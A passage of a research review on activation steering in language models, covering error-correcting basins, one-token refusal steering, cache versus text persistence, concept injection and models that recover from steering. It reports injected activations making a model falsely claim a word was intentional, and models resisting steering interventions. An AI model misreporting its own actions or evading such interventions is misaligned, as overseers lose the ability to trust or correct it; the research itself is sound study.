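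A direction with a high exponent is not necessarily a feature, either. In preliminary experiments, a search for the directions with the highest p found some that did not otherwise behave like features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus might come from a general robustness that training produces, or from layers that return activations to the surface where normal ones lie. Neither explanation would require the model to correct features individually.

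### Basins and barriers

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, explore this more general kind of robustness. They draw a circle through a real activation x, centered on the origin:

point on the circle = |x| · (cos θ · x̂ + sin θ · u)

Here x̂ is x scaled to length one, and u is a direction at right angles to it. Points from the whole circle are passed through a block of one or more layers to measure norm growth and speed. Norm growth is a point's length after the block divided by its length before. Speed is how far the output moves for a small step around the circle. The block packs neighboring points more closely together where speed is low than where it is high.

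In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, real activations grew moderately in length, while points further around the circle grew much more. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones often became shorter. A layer can shorten an activation only by adding a vector that points partly in the opposite direction, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their norm growth approached that of real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as movement toward the regions where real activations lie. That is plausible, but the norms of two activations can grow at the same rate even when the activations represent very different things.

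Speed along a circle through two real activations was usually low near each activation and peaked in between, so the two lay in separate basins with a barrier between them. Pairs of artificial activations mostly shared one basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model and the type of artificial activation. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair, so 0.5 is chance.

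A basin in this sense need not have an attractor, a resting point that draws in activations from every side. In *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) looked for directions that a simplified version of a layer would leave unchanged, and examined what happens to activations nearby. Some of these directions are attractors, and others are saddles, which draw activations in along some directions and push them away along others. They conclude that MLPs often keep activations spread out through saddle-like motion rather than by creating many attractors. A nudge can therefore shrink along the circle a researcher tests and grow in a direction the circle does not cover.

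### One token is enough for a refusal

Finlayson and colleagues then looked for basins along directions that change behavior. To find a direction associated with refusal in the chat model Llama 3 8B Instruct, they subtracted its average activation for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones. When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", its activations lay in one basin, and many tokens had a second, shallower basin in the refusal direction. When it refused to explain how to poison someone, its activations lay in the refusal basin, and many of the maps had a shallow basin on the other side.

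The researchers then asked about the sky again and steered only the first token of the answer, strongly enough to move its activation into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer. Activations at the following tokens also tended to lie in the refusal basin, even though the researchers had not steered those tokens.

Since each new token starts with a fresh residual stream, the refusal must have reached the later tokens through the key-value cache or the words already written. The experiment does not distinguish between these routes. Finlayson and colleagues also give no success rate over many requests, so the experiment illustrates the effect but does not measure how reliably it occurs.

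### Using the basins to choose a strength

Finlayson and colleagues used languages as a measurable test, because a single token usually shows which script the model is writing. They took the average activation at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B for Chinese Wikipedia articles and subtracted the average for English ones. Adding the difference to an English activation often makes the model continue in Chinese. Maps of the activation space showed separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek, with the English basin covering the largest area.

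If steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another, a push can fail by stopping short of the Chinese basin or by overshooting it. The researchers therefore chose a separate strength for each token to land the activation where speed is lowest in the next basin. If the only other basin lay in the opposite direction, as often happened when the output was already Chinese, they did not steer.

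They compared this adaptive method with adding the plain difference between the averages (untuned) and with adding it at the fixed strength that worked best on a separate set of English activations (tuned). An oracle, which picks the best strength for each token after seeing the results, shows the most any choice of strength could achieve. The table gives the percentages of tokens for which the model's most likely continuation was Chinese or clearly not Chinese. The remaining continuations were neutral, such as punctuation.

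| Method | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, other web text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.2 | 18.7 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| Tuned | 11.2 | 8.2 | 68.1 | 74.8 |
| Adaptive | 10.6 | 6.6 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Oracle | 4.4 | 3.9 | 79.1 | 82.4 |

On text from outside Wikipedia, the adaptive method reduced failures from 8.2 to 6.6 percent, closing about a third of the gap between the tuned method and the oracle. On Wikipedia, it closed only about a tenth of the gap. Most of the improvement over the untuned vector came from tuning a single fixed strength, which requires no knowledge of basins.

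Still, the adaptive method makes a real prediction, because it finds the basin from the speed of the activations alone, without checking which language comes out, and the strength it chooses works better. The comparison lacks a simpler adaptive method, such as pushing every activation to the same position along the Chinese direction. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the gain depends on basins and how much comes just from adjusting the strength for each token.

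Steering strength can need adjusting even when no later layers correct the nudge. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes a simplified model in which no layers follow the steering. The probability of the target behavior still follows an S-shaped curve as the strength increases, and the best strength differs from prompt to prompt.

The S-shape comes from converting scores into probabilities. Suppose a Chinese word starts 5 logits behind its only rival and each unit of steering gains it 1 logit. Its probability is 0.7 percent without steering, 5 percent at strength 2, 50 percent at strength 5 and 95 percent at strength 8. If you see only the text, this looks like a threshold. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven language models and mostly found S-shaped curves like this one. A sudden change of behavior is therefore weak evidence of a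 basin. Janiak and colleagues, and Shinkle and Heimersheim, measured distances between activations, which are better evidence because they do not depend on the final probabilities.

### When the layers keep a nudge in place

If there is a barrier between basins, the same layers can undo a weak nudge and preserve a strong one. They pull the activation back toward its old basin unless the nudge carries it past the barrier. In that case they pull it further into the new basin, and a small nudge in the opposite direction would no longer bring it back. A steering vector that does nothing at one strength may therefore work well at twice that strength, so a failed test at a single strength is weak evidence that the direction doesn't influence behavior.

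But weak nudges sometimes work. Engineers usually make a model refuse by steering every token of the request and the answer, at a lower strength than Finlayson and colleagues used for their single token. Either this lower strength still crosses the barrier at some tokens, or later layers only partly erase the pushes that fall short of it, and what remains adds up through the cache. Measuring where the activations fall relative to the barrier at each token during ordinary steering would show which explanation is right.

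Very strong steering does not lead to a stable new behavior either. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as steering strength grows without limit, the steering vector dominates the residual stream and the final normalization removes the vector's length. The next-token probabilities then depend only on the vector, not on the prompt.

Some states may be easier to enter than to leave. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) used prompts that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly. Replacing one activation in a correct run with the matching activation from an incorrect run made the answer incorrect in up to 87.5 percent of trials. The reverse replacement corrected the answer in at most 33.3 percent.

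Akarlar concludes that wrong answers form the more stable basin. However, each combination of layer and direction had only 24 trials, and the model answered correctly only 10.4 percent of the time when it simply tried these prompts again. Wrong answers may have been its usual behavior, in which case any disturbance could have made many correct runs go wrong. Replacing an activation in a correct run with one from another correct run would have tested this, but Akarlar reports no such control.

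It is also uncertain how well the basins describe ordinary conversations. In several experiments, including the one that matched the English and Chinese basins to the model's output, Finlayson and colleagues removed the context and left only the marker that begins a text. Norm growth looked similar when they kept the context. But in a real conversation, attention brings in information from earlier tokens at every layer, which could return a nudged activation to its original basin or help move it into another.

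The behaviors that researchers have mapped are also unusually distinct. A model either refuses or complies, and it usually writes in one script at a time. Moods such as cheerfulness come in degrees, so there may be no barrier between a neutral answer and a cheerful one, just as the output changed gradually between "mist" and "dust". A nudge toward cheerfulness would then have no threshold to cross, but no basin would keep the model cheerful either.

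## What remains of a nudge after it stops?

A finished nudge, such as the single steered token that made a model refuse, can act on later tokens by two routes.

Suppose an engineer adds the cheerful vector at layer 10 while the hotel's chatbot reads the last token of a guest's question, then stops steering. The nudge still has an effect through the cache route. That token's altered keys and values stay in the cache, and later tokens that attend to them pick up some of the difference, which slightly alters their own cache entries too.

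The vector may also have changed the opening words from "Check-out is at 11" to "Wonderful question!" A cheerful opening makes a cheerful second sentence more likely, even in a copy of the model that nobody has steered, so the nudge can persist through the text alone. An engineer who wants to undo the nudge needs to know whether it persists mainly through the text or through the cache. Rebuilding the cache from the transcript removes the altered entries but keeps the cheerful opening, while deleting the opening sentence leaves altered entries in the cache.

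### One token of steering against hundreds

Zhu and Zhu measured how much control remains when steering stops almost immediately. Their prefix steering covers either the last prompt token alone or five tokens starting with it. They tested it on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. In three of the five tasks, the model had to refuse harmful requests, write positively or write politely. In the other two, it had to solve a math problem and end with a line giving the answer, either in a LaTeX box or in plain text.

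For the control score, another language model judged whether each answer showed the target behavior. The capability score is accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, or on the math problems themselves. Zhu and Zhu compared steering over short prefixes with steering at every token, a written instruction, and no steering. They steered either by adding a vector to the activation or by rotating the activation to a chosen angle from the vector without changing the activation's length.

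Steering only the first one or five tokens often kept much of the control that full steering gave, and it usually reduced accuracy less. For refusals in OLMo 3 7B, steering a short prefix kept most of the control, while steering for longer added a little more but reduced accuracy further. Full steering still gave the strongest control in some cases.

Written instructions worked well for positive writing, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to override that tendency.

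The experiments on OLMo 3 7B also included schedules that reduced the strength gradually instead of cutting it off. One fell linearly to zero, and another fell exponentially, leaving 37 percent of the initial strength after 128 tokens. Two further methods adjusted the strength to the model's state at each token. Several of these methods gave more control than a short prefix, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy. A one-token prefix generally preserved more accuracy than a five-token prefix but gave less control.

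The strength of the push varies across these comparisons. For each duration, Zhu and Zhu chose the strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80 percent of the model's normal capability score, from candidates ranging from 0.01 to 10 times the average activation's length. A push that is tolerable on one token may ruin the model's text if repeated at every token. The experiments therefore show that a brief push can replace a long one when engineers are free to choose its strength, but they don't show that repeating a push of the same strength adds nothing.

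The judge also gave each answer in the first three tasks a single label. An answer that began very politely and ended neutrally could still count as polite, so a single label can't show a gradual return to default.

The formatting tasks are better evidence of persistence, because the judge checked only the final line, which the model wrote after working through the problem. A boxed answer is weak evidence that the nudge lasted, since a model that had returned to its default would probably box its answer too. The plain format is therefore the stronger test.

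This result is hard to reconcile with a behavior that fades by a fixed share per token. In Eshraghi and colleagues' equation, a fraction φ of the gap remains after each token. If the working takes 500 tokens, φ would have to be 0.9986 for half of the effect to remain at the end, and at 0.9 almost nothing would remain. The format may instead work like an instruction in the prompt, which has no visible effect until the model reaches the line it applies to.

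### How a steered token can stand in for an instruction

Zhu and Zhu give a mathematical reason to expect this. An attention head's output is a weighted average of values:

output = Σ aᵢvᵢ / Σ aᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value of token i, and aᵢ is its raw attention weight. Adding an instruction word p to the prompt adds one more term to each sum. Steering the last prompt token n has the same effect on the head if it changes that token's weight and value to

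a′ = aₙ + aₚ

v′ = (aₙvₙ + aₚvₚ) / (aₙ + aₚ)

Suppose the last token has a raw weight of 1 and the instruction word would have a weight of 3. The steered token then needs a weight of 4 and a value that is one quarter its old value and three quarters the instruction word's value.

Zhu and Zhu prove that a single added vector can do both, provided that some direction changes the token's weight without changing its value. The match also stays exact for later tokens whose queries differ from the original only in directions perpendicular to a space of at most two dimensions. In a head with 128-dimensional queries, the query can therefore vary in at least 126 dimensions. For other queries, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from this set.

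The proof covers one head in one layer and assumes the rest of the context stays fixed. Different heads may need different vectors, in which case no single vector matches the instruction exactly. In OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu solved for the best vector across all heads and found it pointed partly in the same direction as an ordinary steering vector. So ordinary steering may partly imitate an added instruction, though this result doesn't establish that it does so in a full answer.

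### Trading duration for strength

The same reasoning shows how strong a push at one token must be to replace weaker pushes at many. If an engineer adds λr to every token in a set S, and the attention weights do not change, the sum of weighted values changes by λ Σaᵢ times the value that r contributes. Adding βr to token j alone changes it by βaⱼ times the same value. Setting the two equal gives

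β* = λ · Σaᵢ / aⱼ

where the sum runs over the tokens in S. If λ is 0.1 and the head attends equally to 128 steered tokens, the matching strength at one of them is 0.1 × 128 = 12.8. If that token gets eight times the average attention, the matching strength is 12.8 / 8 = 1.6. A brief nudge is therefore most efficient at a token that later tokens attend to heavily.

The match is approximate because the vector also changes keys, which shifts the attention weights. The more strongly the query responds to that change, the larger the error can be. Zhu and Zhu tested the formula on 100 harmful requests in OLMo 3 7B with λ = 0.1 and 128 steered tokens. Among the single-token strengths they tried, β* came closest on average to reproducing the attention output of full steering. They did not use the formula to choose strengths for their behavioral tests, because matching full steering could also reproduce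 its damage to capability.

The formula also predicts when a single push should fade. If a head attends equally to all tokens and one of them carries a push of 12.8, that token contributes 12.8 / 128 = 0.1 to the average in a 128-token context, and 0.01 in a 1,280-token context. A one-token nudge that acts only through the cache should therefore weaken as the answer grows, unless some heads keep attending to that token, as they might if it resembles an instruction. Under full steering, the contribution stays at λ because every new token also carries the vector.

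### Steering now and then

Intermittent steering falls between a single push and constant steering. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) used it to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that often interrupts itself with "Wait" or "Hmm" to check a result. In this method, one trained model describes an activation in words, and another turns a description back into an activation. Vitenko rewrote descriptions that predicted a doubt so that they predicted the next step of the solution, then subtracted the activation rebuilt from each old description from the one rebuilt from the new. Averaging these differences over 35 places in one solution gave a fixed steering vector.

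VERS adds this vector only at paragraph breaks and scales it to the length of the activation. On a standard set of 1,319 school math problems, it cut the number of generated tokens by 45.8 percent and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points.

Vitenko tested whether the effect wears off by running an earlier version on 120 questions and steering at every break. Breaks make up about 3 to 5 percent of tokens, so the model was steered about 36 times per answer. The table shows the percentage of paragraphs that began with a doubt.

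| Paragraph | Unsteered | Steered | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 5th | 16.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| 6th to 10th | 41.8 | 0.4 | 40.2 |
| 11th to 15th | 39.0 | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| 16th to 20th | 40.7 | 0.0 | 42.9 |
| 21st to 30th | 41.6 | 0.5 | 43.0 |
| 31st to 50th | 46.8 | 0.0 | 43.1 |

The late pushes worked as well as the early ones, and the text did not become more repetitive, so the table shows that the model doesn't adapt to repeated steering. But each paragraph received a new push immediately before the words that Vitenko counted, so we can't tell from the table how long one push lasts. To measure that, a researcher would have to stop pushing after, say, the tenth break and count doubts in the paragraphs that follow.

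In another comparison, on 400 harder problems, Vitenko barred the model from opening paragraphs with words such as "Wait", on the same schedule as the steering but without changing any activation. The ban cut the number of tokens by 24.8 percent, compared with 32.2 percent for steering. So changing a few words alone can achieve about three quarters of the saving, presumably because a paragraph that doesn't start with "Wait" is less likely to turn into a check. The ban did not always stop the checking, and in one example the model went on checking its result in Chinese.

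Eshraghi and colleagues varied the share of steered tokens, p, while keeping the vector and its strength fixed. They steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B toward fear or sadness, or away from toxic language. Some methods chose tokens at random, and others chose tokens where the activation was least aligned with the target. Their feedback controller also considered recent tokens. With about half the tokens steered, the controller produced 89 to 92 percent of the emotional shift from full steering. At the smallest values of p, steering well-chosen tokens produced two to three times as much shift as steering random ones.

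How much text quality fell also depended on the choice of tokens. The next table shows results for Gemma when it was steered away from toxicity while answering ordinary requests. Lower perplexity means more fluent text. The win rate is how often a judging model, GPT-5 mini, chose the steered answer over the unsteered one.

| Tokens steered | Perplexity, random | Perplexity, controller | Win rate, random | Win rate, controller |
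|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 23.0 | – | – |
| 20% | 25.6 | 22.8 | 51.0% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 30.2 | 23.9 | 50.1% | 56.2% |
| 80% | 39.9 | 26.5 | 43.5% | 51.0% |
| All | 41.2 | 41.2 | 43.2% | 43.2% |

With random steering, raising the share of steered tokens from 0 to 20 percent increased perplexity by 2.6, and raising it from 50 to 80 percent increased perplexity by 9.7. Steering therefore does more damage per token when many nearby tokens are also steered, as it would if its lasting effects accumulated.

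The emotional shift followed the opposite pattern, with the first half of the tokens providing most of it. In the simple fading equation, the average shift is pg/(1 − φ), where g is the effect of one steered token, so steering half the tokens should give half the shift, whatever the value of φ. The observed figure of about 90 percent means that some pushes have much larger effects than others, or that the classifier's score levels off near its maximum. The advantage of well-chosen tokens over random ones supports the first explanation but doesn't exclude the second. It also doesn't show how long a push lasts, because the controller kept adding new ones throughout the answer.

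### Cache or text?

Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments do not separate the two routes. A two-by-two test could. A researcher lets a model write 50 tokens under steering, writes another 50 tokens without steering, and prepares four starting points:

| | Normal cache | Edited cache |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsteered text** | Ordinary behavior | Cache route alone |
| **Steered text** | Text route alone | Both routes |

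A researcher can combine steered text with a normal cache by prefilling, which means giving the steered text to the unsteered model as the start of its answer. The researcher can also combine unsteered text with an edited cache by running that text through the model while adding the vector at each token. In both cases, the model then continues the answer without steering.

Suppose the next paragraph scores 3 for cheerfulness with neither the text nor the cache changed, 4 with only the cache changed, 7 with only the text changed, and 8 with both changed. The text then contributes 4 points and the cache 1. If the last score were 10 instead, the two changes would be reinforcing each other.

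Vitenko compared the two cells by running the same 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice, once with the vector at the paragraph breaks and once without it. The vector typically changed the probability of tokens right after a break by a factor of 793. For all other tokens, which the vector could reach only through the cache, the typical ratio was 1.00, and 99.1 percent of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2.

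That is good evidence that cached edits hardly affect most of the text. But the remaining 0.9 percent comes to about 22 tokens per answer, and a few changed words at important points could redirect a solution. The test also leaves out the tokens that matter most for doubt. The choice of whether to write "Wait" comes right after a break, and every token there had just received a new push, so the test doesn't measure whether the earlier edits alone would suppress a doubt.

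In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B the same unsteered first exchange in two conditions. In one, they added a vector for a concept such as love or bread while the model stored the exchange in its cache, then removed the vector. In both, they then asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. Because the text was identical, any difference in the answers had to come from the cache.

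By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model could detect such an injection, the injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. The altered cache was present in both cases. Converting intermediate activations into word scores revealed a strong "yes" signal around layers 58 to 62 of 64, which weakened sharply in the last few layers. A model can therefore give its default answer while its activations still contain a trace of the nudge.

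The trace moved the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 points on unrelated factual questions but by up to 25.8 points on questions that the model often gets wrong, so it affected more than just questions about injection. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect on the injection question. The prompt brings out the trace differently in different models. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered detection accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent.

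*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers placed an out-of-place word in an answer by Claude Opus 4.1 and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident. When the researchers injected the word's concept into the activations for the text before it, the model claimed that the word had been intentional. The visible conversation was the same in both cases, but the change to the earlier activations altered how the model explained the word.

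Other researchers edit the cache of an ordinary prompt and then let the model write freely. Belitsky and colleagues changed the keys and values at a single position in every layer, using vectors from examples that included explicit reasoning. All six models they tested gave longer answers. Llama 3.1 8B's average answer grew from 156 tokens to 297, compared with 175 when the prompt told it to think step by step.

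After a cache edit with vectors for particular styles, 95 percent of a small model's answers followed a numbered-step format and 90 percent argued by analogy, but only 15 percent matched a rarer format with bracketed premises. The answers by analogy all opened with "Just like", which would encourage the model to continue the comparison. The cache edit clearly started the behavior, but from the second word onward, both the edit and the text already written could sustain it.

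The stored values seem to be the safer part of the cache to edit. In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), changing the values steered the model, and changing only those in the middle third of the layers worked as well as changing all of them. Changing both keys and values lowered coherence to 27 percent. Many models rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position in the text, so a key difference computed at one position may not fit another. Belitsky and colleagues edited keys without such damage, but at much lower strengths than they used for the values.

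Researchers have run each of the four cells, but not all four on the same model and behavior. That comparison matters especially for the refusals and answer formats that persist under prefix steering. For the answer format, a researcher could copy the model's working from a steered run, remove any mention of the format, and let an untouched model write the last line. If it boxes the answer, the steered run depended on the cache.

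### When the model goes back to its usual behavior

Sometimes a nudge in the wrong place has no lasting effect. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) used vectors for verb tense to steer two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In one task, they showed the model sentences written twice, then had it repeat a new one. They tried to change "It is snowing" to the past tense by steering at different points in Llama 3.1 8B.

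| Where they steered | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Final token of the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Throughout the answer | It was a day… |
| Generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. |
| First verb token of the answer | It is snowing. |

Prefix steering at the final prompt token can produce a refusal, but it had no effect here. The answer begins with "It" in either tense, so steering there could not change the first word. When the model reached the verb, it could still copy "is" from the prompt, where the cache entries were normal. Steering at the first verb token came too late, because the model had already written "is". Steering throughout the answer changed the tense, but the answer no longer mentioned snow.

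The first row is a clear case of the cache route. The prompt still contained "is snowing", and the model predicted its answer from unedited tokens, so the past tense had to reach the answer through attention. The edit also had to cover all the verb tokens, since an unedited one still supplied the present tense. The study was small, with three examples per task and two target tenses, and the prompt edits failed in a second task that required translating a sentence into another tense.

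Whether a behavior lasts after the nudge stops seems to depend on when the model makes the relevant choice. A refusal begins with the first few words, and the rest of the answer follows from them. An answer format can stay in the cache, as an instruction would, until the model writes the last line. The model chooses a verb's tense or a paragraph's opening word at one particular point, using the information available there, so a nudge works best just before that point. Moods such as politeness or sadness don't clearly fit either pattern. The existing scores cover whole answers, so they don't show whether these moods weaken from one sentence to the next.

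Steering can also depend on the vector remaining in place within the computation of a single token. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. The effect should survive the subtraction if the layers in between have already turned the vector into a decision. In all 14 cases with a clear steering effect, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, at blocks 22 to 24 in a Qwen model and 18 to 25 in a Llama model.

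This test may understate what the layers in between retain. If they have already canceled 30 percent of the vector, subtracting the full vector leaves −0.3v, a push in the opposite direction. Subtracting only what remains of the vector would be a fairer test.

A return to default behavior is harder to detect over a conversation. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward empathy, switched the steering on or off between turns, and had people rate the results from 1 to 5.

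| Earlier turns | Later turns | Overall | Emotional quality | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Unsteered | 3.08 | 3.07 | 3.19 |
| Unsteered | Steered | 3.16 | 3.05 | 2.88 |
| Steered | Unsteered | 3.37 | 3.18 | 3.88 |
| Steered | Steered | 3.44 | 3.39 | 3.41 |

About 80 percent of the benefit in overall score remained after the steering stopped. Only about a third remained for emotional quality, which is closer to what the vector was meant to change. None of the differences is statistically significant, with 10 to 38 ratings per condition. The ratings may also be too coarse to detect a return to default behavior, since turning steering on for the later turns left emotional quality almost the same as with no steering.

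A chat service may discard a conversation's cache between messages and rebuild it from the transcript. If it does this after steering has ended, only the text can carry the effect into the next turn. Researchers could test how much the saved cache adds to the effect by continuing the same conversations from both the saved cache and a rebuilt one.

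## Can a model recover while the nudge is still being applied?

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that a model can occasionally return to its task while constant steering is still being applied. Llama-3.3-70B, a chat model from Meta, sometimes breaks off a derailed answer, writes something like "wait, that's not right" and goes back to the question. The researchers call this endogenous steering resistance, or ESR.

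### A probability lesson about body positions

The researchers gave five chat models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. For each answer, they picked a sparse autoencoder latent unrelated to the question and added its direction at every generated token. They excluded the 100 latents most active in the model's normal answers to that question. Where labels were available, they also excluded the more abstract latents, because it is hard to tell when an abstract topic has taken over an answer.

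Some latents derail a model at much lower strengths than others. The researchers therefore calibrated the strength separately for each latent, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the first attempt. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the answers and split them into attempts, but only where the model explicitly started over. An answer counts as ESR if it contains a restart and the last attempt scores higher than the first:

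ESR rate = (share of answers with a restart) × (share of those answers that improve)

In one trial, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability, and the latent represented lists of human body positions. The model told the reader to stand with feet together, lean forward and count how many times they felt a "zap", a number it claimed was proportional to the probability. After similar advice about sitting, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologized and described real methods such as counting outcomes. The score rose from 0 to 75. The recovery was incomplete because the corrected part still mentioned Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

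Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 percent of 4,877 steered answers and improved in 3.8 percent, so about half of its restarts helped. The other models, Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, restarted in at most 1.2 percent of answers and improved in under 1 percent. Without steering, 7,892 answers contained no restarts, so the steering causes them.

The result does not depend on one judge, since four other judging models also gave Llama-3.3-70B the highest rate. It does not depend on sparse autoencoders either. Vectors that the researchers made from random Wikipedia article titles gave an ESR rate of 3.6 percent, though from only 278 answers.

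### Why recovery peaks at intermediate strength

A model can recover only if the steering first derails the answer, the model then restarts, and the new attempt is better. Stronger steering makes derailment more likely, but it makes a restart and a better new attempt less likely. The table uses made-up numbers to show how recovery can therefore peak at an intermediate steering strength.

| Push | Answers derailed | Derailed answers with a restart | Restarts that help | Answers that recover |
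|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 10% | 90% | 0.45% |
| Medium | 70% | 10% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Very strong | 100% | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |

McKenzie and colleagues found a peak of this kind when they tested Llama-3.3-70B at ten strengths. Restarts and successful recoveries were both most common slightly below the calibrated strength, at 2.7 percent and 1.0 percent respectively. Restarts succeeded most often, 83 percent of the time, when the push was somewhat weaker still. The rates are lower than in the main experiment because the researchers applied the same strength to every latent, which was too much for some and too little for others.

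The exact position of the peak is uncertain because there were only about 226 answers at each strength, so 2.7 percent is six restarts and 1.0 percent is two recoveries. But the shape fits *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), which reports tests of three smaller models on 150 concepts. As strength increased, fewer answers ignored the vector and more broke down, so successful steering peaked at intermediate strengths. ESR needs much the same range of strengths, where the answer is off topic but the model can still write coherent sentences.

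ESR fails when the disturbance is largest, whereas homeostasis would require a response that grows with the deviation.

### Reading the mistake

A model could restart its answer because something in its activations detects the added vector, or because the text is visibly wrong, as when an answer about probability discusses standing positions. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues prefilled Llama-3.3-70B's responses with the openings of off-topic steered answers and switched the steering off.

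| Condition | Answers | Restarted | Restarts that improved the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, 500 characters of off-topic text | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, no prefilling | not given | 2–3% | about 50% |

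The text alone can trigger a restart, since the unsteered runs had no vector to detect. Detecting the vector might still contribute when one is present, but the lower restart rate under steering suggests that the vector mostly hinders restarts. It also causes many corrections to fail, with only half succeeding while it is active.

The two rates are not strictly comparable. The steered answers were new answers to the same questions, not continuations of the same openings, and some of them probably never left the topic. The researchers also excluded questions where the model corrected itself early, because they needed long off-topic passages to cut from, which is why the steered rate here is 2 to 3 percent rather than 7.4 percent. If a third of the steered answers stayed on topic, the restart rate among the rest would be 3 to 4.5 percent, still below the lowest unsteered rate.

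### Staying on topic afterward

After the restart, the model writes the rest of the answer under the same nudge. On-topic text tends to lead to more on-topic text, so the corrected sentences might be enough to keep the rest on topic.

McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 ESR episodes, using a simpler relevance score that is not comparable with the earlier ones. Steered answers with no prefix scored 8.7. The researchers then started each answer with an on-topic passage that the model had written without steering, matched in length to the corrected part of the original answer. The steered continuation scored 30.4. The text the model wrote after correcting itself in the original answers, also under steering, scored 54.5.

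The rise from 8.7 to 30.4 shows that on-topic context helps a model resist the vector. The further rise to 54.5 shows that not every on-topic passage of the same length works as well as the correction. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that ordinary continuation accounts for about half of the recovery. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, which explicitly rejects the wrong topic, or from an internal mechanism that the correction triggers.

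Selection could also explain part of the gap. An answer counts as ESR only if its later attempt improved, so the 54.5 comes only from corrections that worked. The steered continuations of the on-topic passages were not filtered this way. A fairer test would cut each answer right after a sentence like "Wait, I made a mistake!", generate several new steered continuations from that point, and include the failures in the average.

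### Latents linked to self-correction

To look for an internal mechanism, the researchers shuffled the model's unsteered answers so that each one followed the wrong question. They found 26 candidate latents that behaved differently in the right and wrong pairings. Setting all 26 to zero during steering cut the restart rate from 7.4 to 5.5 percent and the ESR rate from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while first attempts scored about the same. Zeroing three sets of random latents, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, produced no reduction.

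So the 26 latents contribute to restarts, although three quarters of the restarts still happen without them. The evidence is weaker on 20 new questions from other subjects, where the ESR rate fell from 5.0 to 3.8 percent, or from about 12 answers to 9.

The latents' function is less clear. Their automatic labels include "Hesitation and uncertainty markers" but also the acknowledgments sections of academic papers. If the latents detected off-topic text, removing the ones that are more active in such text should lower the ESR rate the most. On the new questions, removing those 18 lowered the rate to 3.3 percent, and removing the other 8 lowered it to 2.9 percent.

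The latents were 4.4 times as active in the off-topic part of self-corrected answers as in answers that needed no correction, and still 2.1 times as active after the correction. The search that found them used only unsteered text, so they can respond to a mismatch between question and answer without any steering vector. Their activity therefore fits the reading explanation at least as well as the idea that they monitor for steering.

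### More attempts, no better success

McKenzie and colleagues made restarts much more common by adding one sentence to each question, which told the model to stop and return to the topic if it noticed itself drifting. Llama-3.3-70B then restarted in 31.7 percent of answers and improved in 14.8 percent. About 47 percent of restarts helped, compared with 51 percent before, so the instruction made restarts more frequent but didn't make them more likely to help. The effect was smaller in smaller models.

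Training had a similar result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote example answers containing an off-topic passage, such as one about Roman aqueducts in an answer about adding fractions, followed by an admission of the error and a new attempt. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of these and normal answers. They excluded the off-topic passages from the training objective so that the model would learn to correct itself without learning to go off topic. With more of these examples in the mixture, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that helped stayed about the same.

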